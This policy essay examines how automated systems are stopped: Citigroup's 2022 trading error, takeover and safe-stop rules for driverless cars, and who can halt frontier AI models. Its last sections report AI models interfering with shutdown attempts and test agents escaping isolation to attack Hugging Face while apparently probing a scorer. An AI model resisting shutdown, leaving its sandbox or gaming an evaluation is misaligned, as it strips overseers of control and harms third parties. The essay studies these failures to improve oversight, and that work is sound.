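The order system had a field showing the value of the basket, which should have revealed the mistake. That morning the field's price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and continued, although the correct total appeared elsewhere on the screen.

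A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from "hard blocks", which a trader couldn't override. Most came from "soft blocks", and the trader dismissed all of those with one click. A final confirmation box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
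| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The main hard block applied a $2 billion limit to each order separately. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. No hard block limited the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the whole basket.

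By the time the trader cancelled the basket, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day, which helped limit the amount sold. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million, about $3.5 million for each minute of trading.

The automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, while the two teams responsible for real-time monitoring stopped none of it. One team was on leave, and its replacements received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't escalate them. Instead, they phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's other main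 financial regulator. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake while checking a separate risk screen at 9:07. He or she needed several attempts to cancel the basket and finished at 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after trading began. An effective kill function shouldn't take three and a half minutes to use, although some of that time was spent finding the error.

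Citigroup had tested its algorithms one system at a time, without following an order through all of them. This may be why nobody had found out what a missing price feed would do to the trader's final check. In 2018 its internal auditors tested 19 controls on the business that included this desk, and judged that all 19 were operating effectively but four were badly designed. The PRA had also repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls. The two regulators together fined Citigroup about £61.6 million.

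### How supervisors check

The Citigroup fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), and the Knight case was the SEC's first under the market access rule. Both regulators acted after a failure had affected the whole market, although routine supervision is supposed to find weak controls earlier.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA read their self-assessments and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms about particular areas. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Most introduced new algorithms slowly, often with small pilot trades.

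The weaknesses were mostly in testing and responsibility. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations. Some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for particular controls. Compliance staff at some firms didn't understand the controls well, which would make it hard for them to challenge a trader. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances of progress from two of the ten firms.

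The published review contains no findings on kill functions. The regulation requires firms to stress-test their controls, including the kill function, every year at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. But each firm designs its own test and runs it away from live trading, and the results aren't public. A regulator could ask for a stopping time, as robot engineers do. For a trading firm, this would be the time from the decision to stop until the exchange confirms the last cancellation. The regulator could also ask how many new orders the algorithm sent during that time.

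European supervisors have also focused on preventing bad orders. In 2024 ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had them, but the way firms implemented and governed them varied and was "not always robust" (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025). In February 2026 ESMA followed this with a briefing for national supervisors that also touches on AI (ESMA, 2026) but isn't binding (CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*). Supervisors should check that a firm's yearly self-assessment covers its use of AI, and the firm should be able to explain how AI affects its trading decisions (Linklaters, *MiFID II*).

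Machine learning complicates some of these controls more than others. A limit on order size works the same way however the algorithm chose the order, like a robot's separate safety controller. Testing is harder. If a model retrains every night on the day's prices, the firm has to decide whether each new version is a material change that someone must review. The FCA found that some firms had not clearly documented what they meant by a material change.

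### Who should pull the trigger

The main argument for automatic triggers is speed. At Knight's average rate, a working $2 million limit would have acted within a second, whereas its staff took 45 minutes. Warnings also provide little control if people can dismiss them without reading them. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails, and Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of messages at once.

The argument against automatic triggers is that they also stop legitimate trading. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices swing violently, Citigroup loosened a trigger that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. It raised the threshold to 15%. The change was reasonable in a market where a 5% move might mean nothing, but nobody reviewed the new setting for more than two years. On 2 May 2022 the trigger suspended only eight orders, and the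 FCA concluded that the old setting would have stopped more.

An automatic trigger can be worth having despite false alarms. Suppose it wrongly halts a firm's trading 20 times a year and each halt costs $100,000, or $2 million a year in total. If the trigger would end a failure like Knight's ten minutes sooner, it would save about $102 million. It would therefore pay for itself if the firm could expect such a failure more than once in 51 years. This calculation leaves out the cost to everyone else if many firms' triggers go off together in a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

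That danger depends on what sets off the trigger. Price triggers react to the market, so they are likely to go off at many firms on the same day. Triggers based on a firm's own behaviour should cause fewer false alarms. For example, Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Market turmoil would not explain why 212 customer orders had produced millions of child orders. At Citigroup, limits on the rate of messages suspended at least 226 orders, far more than the price trigger did.

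I think firms should therefore let software enforce limits on their own behaviour and, where possible, have it suspend a single order or algorithm. People are better placed to decide whether to withdraw from the market entirely, since that depends on the firm's hedges and what other traders are doing. People should also decide when to restart, as the EU's repetition limit requires, though the regulation doesn't specify what they must check first.

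Firms also have to protect the limits from staff who find them inconvenient. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders at Citigroup changed a maximum order size in another of the firm's systems 985 times without the required approval. A firm could have its software reject unapproved changes, and could give every temporary change an expiry date. Citigroup's 15% setting would then have gone back to 5% after a month unless someone had justified keeping it.

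## Driverless cars: human takeover and the safe stop

Some automated cars rely on a driver to take over when they reach their limits, while others carry only passengers. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and is separate from EASA's levels for aircraft. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and the person behind the wheel can look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, drives itself within a defined area and needs no driver there. (A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere.)

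A Level 3 car that can't continue signals its driver to take over and stops by itself only if the driver doesn't respond. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state with nobody behind the wheel. This is hard in a city, where a stopped car can block other people who need the road.

### Ten seconds to take over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. Drivers can use the systems only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and separated from oncoming traffic by a barrier or something similar.

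The car must check that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement. If it can't find two, it warns the driver and begins a takeover request within 15 seconds. It also begins a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

A takeover works like this:

1. The car detects that it can't continue, for example because of roadworks or a motorway exit.
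2. It alerts the driver with a light and a sound or vibration, and switches off any film on its own screen. It keeps driving in the meantime.
3. Within four seconds, the warning becomes more insistent and includes a vibration.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the first alert. After a severe failure it can begin at once.
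5. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes, normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.
6. The car stays there until the driver moves it, and the driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so it stops 524 metres after the first alert. The car must give the alert early enough to stop before a motorway exit. It can't give that much warning of a load that has just fallen off a lorry, so the regulation separately requires it to be able to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help.

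According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules limit this. A light knock on the steering wheel must not count as an override, and the force needed depends on whether the driver seems to be paying attention. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must ensure that the driver has control of the steering. The car may also weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. I think this exception is reasonable for a driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel, but it means that the software can sometimes overrule the driver.

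### How long drivers need

In experiments, most drivers respond in well under ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when they had a phone or tablet in their hands, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover before.

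The average takeover time isn't much use for setting a deadline, because the slowest drivers are the ones who miss it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were only watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest took about 26 seconds when watching the road and 21 seconds when reading. Under Regulation 157, the car could have begun to stop long before these slowest drivers took the wheel.

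Drivers who have to hurry may also take over badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally made worse decisions.

In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. Regulation 157 lets the system switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road, so it may hand over control before the driver can steer well.

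Drivers probably take over faster in these experiments than they would on the road. People in a simulator know that something will happen during the session, whereas a commuter may go months without a takeover request.

The regulation allows for slow drivers better than Boeing's assessment of MCAS allowed for slow pilots, because it requires the car to take a specific action if nobody responds. But that action can itself be dangerous. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable in a 30 km/h traffic jam but terrible on a clear motorway, so the regulation permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, although the hard shoulder may still not be free.

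### Stopping with nobody behind the wheel

A driverless car that can't continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. For example, a car with a broken sensor might turn into a side street and park.

The definition covers only the risk of a crash. A car stopped in front of a fire station with its hazard lights on may be very unlikely to hit anything, but it blocks the fire engine.

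Companies try to avoid unnecessary stops by having people help the car remotely. Waymo's "fleet response" agents respond to requests from the software when it encounters an unusual situation, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). For example, an agent might look at the camera images and confirm that a lane is closed. The software keeps driving the car, and the agent doesn't steer it.

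A remote agent can help many cars because few of them need help at the same time. A car can't check the agent's availability the way a Level 3 car checks its driver's, because the agent has no seat belt or steering wheel.

### The Cruise car that moved after it stopped

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

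Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact so that it wouldn't block traffic. If the software had recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have stayed where it was.

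One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent, whose report Cruise paid for, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

The designers' rule of pulling over after a crash is sensible for most minor crashes. But to choose a safe manoeuvre, the car had to identify what it had hit, using the same perception system that had just failed. Staying still would have been the better default when the software couldn't locate the person the car had been about to hit.

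California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said that the video Cruise showed them the day after the crash ended at the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody from Cruise had told the officials about the dragging.

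A regulator needs to see the whole stop to judge whether it was safe. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a crash, but it never restarted its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at dark junctions or in traffic lanes and stayed there.

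Waymo gave the California Public Utilities Commission data showing 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. City officials described these as stops of at least two minutes, ABC7 News reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers instead to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is probably a mistake. Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city, so some must have stopped more than once.

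People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of the cars. According to the SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes how the city tried to reach the company. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the mayor apparently didn't find out immediately. At 8:24 p.m., after a phone call, the chief executive wrote that "all locations are clear", although her teams were still finding new locations. A safety procedure is inadequate if stopping the cars depends on the mayor having the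 chief executive's phone number.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But sometimes a car sends a confirmation request to a remote agent before it crosses. So many cars did this at once that the agents fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

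Waymo later told the city's supervisors that about 70 people are on duty at a time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet has more than 2,500 cars, so there is roughly one person for every 36 cars. This may be enough on an ordinary day. The real figures for requests are unknown, but suppose each takes a minute to handle, so that 70 agents can answer 70 a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to answer. Any system like this works well until demand exceeds its capacity, and then delays grow quickly.

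Experts disagreed about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the problem was too much human involvement. In his view, the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but regulators had required them to have one. CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, which differs slightly from Waymo's explanation that there was a backlog.

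Both failures could have happened, and more agents would have helped only with the backlog. In either case, a car needs a safe way to respond when it gets no answer. Regulation 157 specifies what a Level 3 car must do after ten seconds without a response from its driver. Some of Waymo's cars seem to have had no comparable fallback, or one that left them in the junction.

A fallback that works for one car may fail for hundreds. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. To clear a jam like that, someone has to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote agents handle each car separately.

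Waymo's fix was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. Sending fewer requests should prevent the same queue, but it also removes a human check at some of the junctions where a mistake would be most dangerous.

The cars also can't stay stopped indefinitely, because their batteries run down. In July 2026, Waymos stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked roads for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

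### How regulators responded

San Francisco could do little because the state regulates robotaxis. The Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo on 9 January 2026. Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The DMV said it was writing rules to hold remote drivers to high standards for safety and responsiveness.

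The city's supervisors held their own hearing on 2 March. Waymo apologised and described better training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. But according to the SFCTA, it declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would have more capacity. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the next big power cut would go better.

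After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thought regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Waymo could provide some of that proof with a drill that simulates 1,000 cars driving without working traffic lights and with half their usual mobile coverage, and measures how long each one blocks a road.

### What a disengagement report counts

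California has for years asked companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements. Its testing rules define a disengagement as the autonomous mode ending because the technology has failed or because safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. Newspapers and investors rank the companies by test miles per disengagement.

For 2022, Cruise reported 9 disengagements in 863,111 miles with test drivers, or one every 95,901 miles. Waymo reported one about every 17,000 miles. Cruise's rate was less than a fifth of Waymo's, but the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits less than a year after the reporting period ended.

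Miles per disengagement is a misleading figure partly because it depends on the test drivers. Suppose a cautious driver takes over at every group of cyclists, 100 times in 10,000 miles, while a bolder driver waits to see what the car does and takes over twice in the same distance. The bolder driver's company can report 5,000 miles per disengagement instead of 100, even if the cars have identical software. A company that wants a good figure therefore has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening, which regulators should not want.

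The figure also depends on where the company tests, because a mile on an empty suburban road counts the same as a mile through central San Francisco at rush hour. Companies themselves decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, and only those count.

The reports cover only testing, so they leave out the commercial rides that now make up much of the driving. They would also have left out most of what went wrong in the power cut, because a car that waits in a junction for a remote agent may still be in autonomous mode, in which case it hasn't disengaged.

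The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the rules let the department restrict part of a company's driverless operations for public safety and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The department's 2025 draft proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports on events such as system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars. A fire chief would find a count of immobilised cars more useful than miles per disengagement.

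### How many miles a safety claim needs

Counting crashes avoids some of these problems, but serious crashes are rare. A million miles without a fatal crash is weak evidence that a driverless car is safe, because most human drivers could achieve the same.

If an event happens at an average rate of *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

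Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without an event to show that it does better than American drivers did at the time.

| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
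| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now provides more than half a million trips a week. If those trips average five miles, its fleet would cover the same distance in about two years.

In December 2025 Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, 100 million miles would show only that the death rate was below 3 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human rate in the table. The same distance is more than enough to compare injury rates, which are a better basis for the company's claim to improve road safety.

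These are minimum distances, because a fleet that size will have some deaths. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

As with a robot's person detector, each software update makes the miles driven before it somewhat weaker evidence. A company can reasonably argue that a small change to how cars treat dark traffic signals doesn't affect how they detect cyclists, but it is then relying on that argument as well as on the miles.

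Mileage is especially poor evidence about unusual stops. If a company's cars had driven three million miles without dragging anybody, the company could be 95% confident that this happens less than once per million miles. A fleet that drives 2.5 million miles a week could still drag two or three people a week at that rate.

### The UN's safety case

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case rather than rely on mileage alone. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, which Habli recommends for AI in general.

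There are two sets of rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They cover Levels 3 to 5, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation was expected to take effect about a month after adoption. Even then, it won't be binding everywhere. Canada, for example, must first put the rules into its own law.

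The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. Under the proposed global regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer has to test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After launch, it must keep monitoring and reporting how the cars perform, and the cars must record safety-related data. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and can't rely on software that keeps modifying itself while driving.

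A safety case could address the Cruise failure more directly than a record of miles driven, however long. The company would have to claim, for instance, that after a collision its car stays still until it has established that nobody is underneath. An auditor could then ask how the car establishes this, what happens if it classifies the crash wrongly, and whether anybody has tested it with a dummy under the front axle. For Waymo, the claim might be that no car blocks a junction for more than two minutes when its remote agent doesn't answer.

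A safety case can address only the hazards someone has thought of. Cruise's engineers wrote a rule for what the car should do after a crash, and it was right for most crashes. An auditor who checked only that the rule existed and that the car followed it would have approved it. Monitoring after launch is meant to catch what the safety case missed, but someone may already have been hurt by then.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft didn't set a single, clear performance threshold. This makes sense, because no one number covers both a motorway in fog and a dark junction. But it leaves much to the auditor's judgement, just as the word "effective" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves much to the provider's. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems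 Adopted*, but called them the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. I think its caution is right.

### Getting back on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Six days earlier, three had driven into a construction closure on US Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Nobody was hurt there. The next day, another had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The order was much narrower than Cruise's suspension because Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets. Waymo also chose to stop driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

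Waymo had already tried to fix this problem once. Freedom Bunker reports that in May, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo paused its freeway trips, recalled all 3,871 of its cars, updated the software and began returning to freeways in late July. The cars were driving into construction zones again within about three months.

The restriction will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. It must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This condition for returning to service is clearer than those in most AI rules, but the DMV's public statement doesn't set a numerical threshold.

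The rule of three, applied to closures instead of miles, could show how many closures the cars would need to handle correctly. If the DMV wanted to be 95% confident that Waymo's cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 freeway closures, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 without wrongly entering any. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it could collect many of these cases without putting road workers at much risk. It would also have to record every specialist takeover near a closure and count it as a failure unless it could show that the car would have kept out by itself.

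## Frontier AI models and agents: who can halt them and how

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are harder to stop than driverless cars. California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways because the state licenses driverless cars and anyone can see where a car is. No US agency licenses frontier models, one model can serve millions of people at once, and an agent built on it can work on several companies' computers. Two emergencies in the summer of 2026 showed how little anyone had settled about who could halt these models.

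### Five places to stop an agent

Perez describes four kinds of stop. An escalator has a red button that anyone may press. A process plant, such as a refinery, must be shut down in the right sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. Many parties share control of AI agents, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system itself may evade the attempt to stop it.

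Even an escalator's stop button works only if someone presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Although the danger was visible and the button was marked, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. People near a malfunctioning AI agent may not see the danger and may have no button to press.

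Suppose a furniture company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The model runs in the developer's data centre, the program that directs the agent runs on a server the company rents from a cloud provider, and the agent has a password for the company's bank account. The agent starts paying invoices twice. The table shows where someone could intervene.

| Point of control | Who controls it | What stops | What may continue |
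|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer | The model's answers to the company | Payments the agent has already scheduled |
| Credentials | The company and its bank | The agent's use of the bank account | The agent's work in its other accounts |
| Running tasks | The company | The program that directs the agent | Jobs it started on other machines |
| Cloud capacity | The cloud provider | Everything on the rented server | Anything on other providers' servers |
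| Copied weights | Whoever holds the copy | That copy of the model | Every other copy |

Cancelling the bank password is probably the best first move, because it protects the money while staff work out what went wrong. They would still have to look for scheduled payments and find out which suppliers the agent had paid twice and which it hadn't paid. Staff at a trading firm have similar work to do after using its kill function.

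Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the hardest to control. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights, and a government could then block new downloads but couldn't control the copies people already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Withdrawing a closed model might therefore keep its abilities out of general circulation for only a few months.

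The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on agents. The report lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. It concludes that no single party can make them safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, the companies that use agents, cloud providers and open-source projects.

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that, in experiments, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the stop outside the agent's reach, much as robot makers keep the emergency stop separate from the software that moves the arm. If the agent can change settings on its server, the stop should be on another machine, under an account the agent can't use.

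### Holding back a release

A model is easiest to stop before anyone outside the company depends on it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

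Frontier AI developers generally connect risk assessment to release in the same way. They name the dangers that worry them, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and decide in advance how capable a model must be to cause concern. They then test each new model, and if it crosses a threshold, they need stronger safeguards before going ahead. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

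The developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the safeguards, so how strict a framework is depends on the company applying it. Competition also weakens the commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI might release a model that the framework would otherwise have held back.

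The frameworks are also vague about who can order a halt. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combined them with other public documents to describe a typical developer that uses AI agents to write its own code, then looked for gaps using methods from older safety-critical industries. The documents were fairly detailed about access controls and monitoring but named nobody with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute the agents. One role could temporarily expand an agent's deployment before an audit, but no role had the matching power to reduce it.

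A developer may have assigned this power without saying so publicly, so Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that nobody inside these companies has it. But outsiders can't check an arrangement they don't know about, and in an emergency employees may lose time working out who is allowed to decide.

A manager with full authority to stop AI agents might still act too late, because agents work quickly and monitoring is delayed. The typical developer in the analysis has a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that carries out ten commands a minute would complete 300 before monitoring caught up with the first, and a hundred such agents would complete 30,000.

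### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme run with the US government.

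Three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

An order about foreigners therefore cut off Americans as well. To cut off only certain users, an AI developer would need records of who its users are, much as investment firms record who is behind each trade. But collecting every user's nationality would be intrusive, and few developers would have expected to need it.

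The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It did not disclose a specific national-security finding, publish the directive, or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

The point about other models is the strongest of these, because if Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 alone would have protected very few people. The absence of harm is less persuasive, because an emergency power isn't much help if officials can use it only after serious harm has occurred. China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause of the crashes. But it was responding to two known crashes, whereas the Commerce Department asked the public to trust evidence it hadn't shown.

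Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such process existed. A presidential order signed a week before the directive recognised the risks of frontier models and agents but didn't establish who could order a halt. That same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. The government's influence in that case depended on voluntary agreements.

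Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of gradual, evidence-based return. The evidence was fairly limited, however, because it showed that the new classifier blocked the bypass that had prompted the directive but not that the safeguards would resist other methods.

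### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that Perez summarises. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

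Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

During those four days, Hugging Face knew about the attack and could block the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't switch them off, so they might have moved on to someone else's. OpenAI could have switched them off, but it hadn't recognised the attack as its own. A government kill switch wouldn't have solved this problem, because an official wouldn't have known which developer to call. The official could only have ordered every developer to stop its tests, on evidence that didn't implicate any particular one.

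Better tracing would therefore have helped more than a faster off switch. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity among their ten principles for agents and recommend research into identifying agents so that people can trace their actions. An agent that breaks the rules may not carry its identification, so developers also need reliable records of the connections their test machines make. A victim could then send a few technical details to the main developers, and each could check its records for a match.

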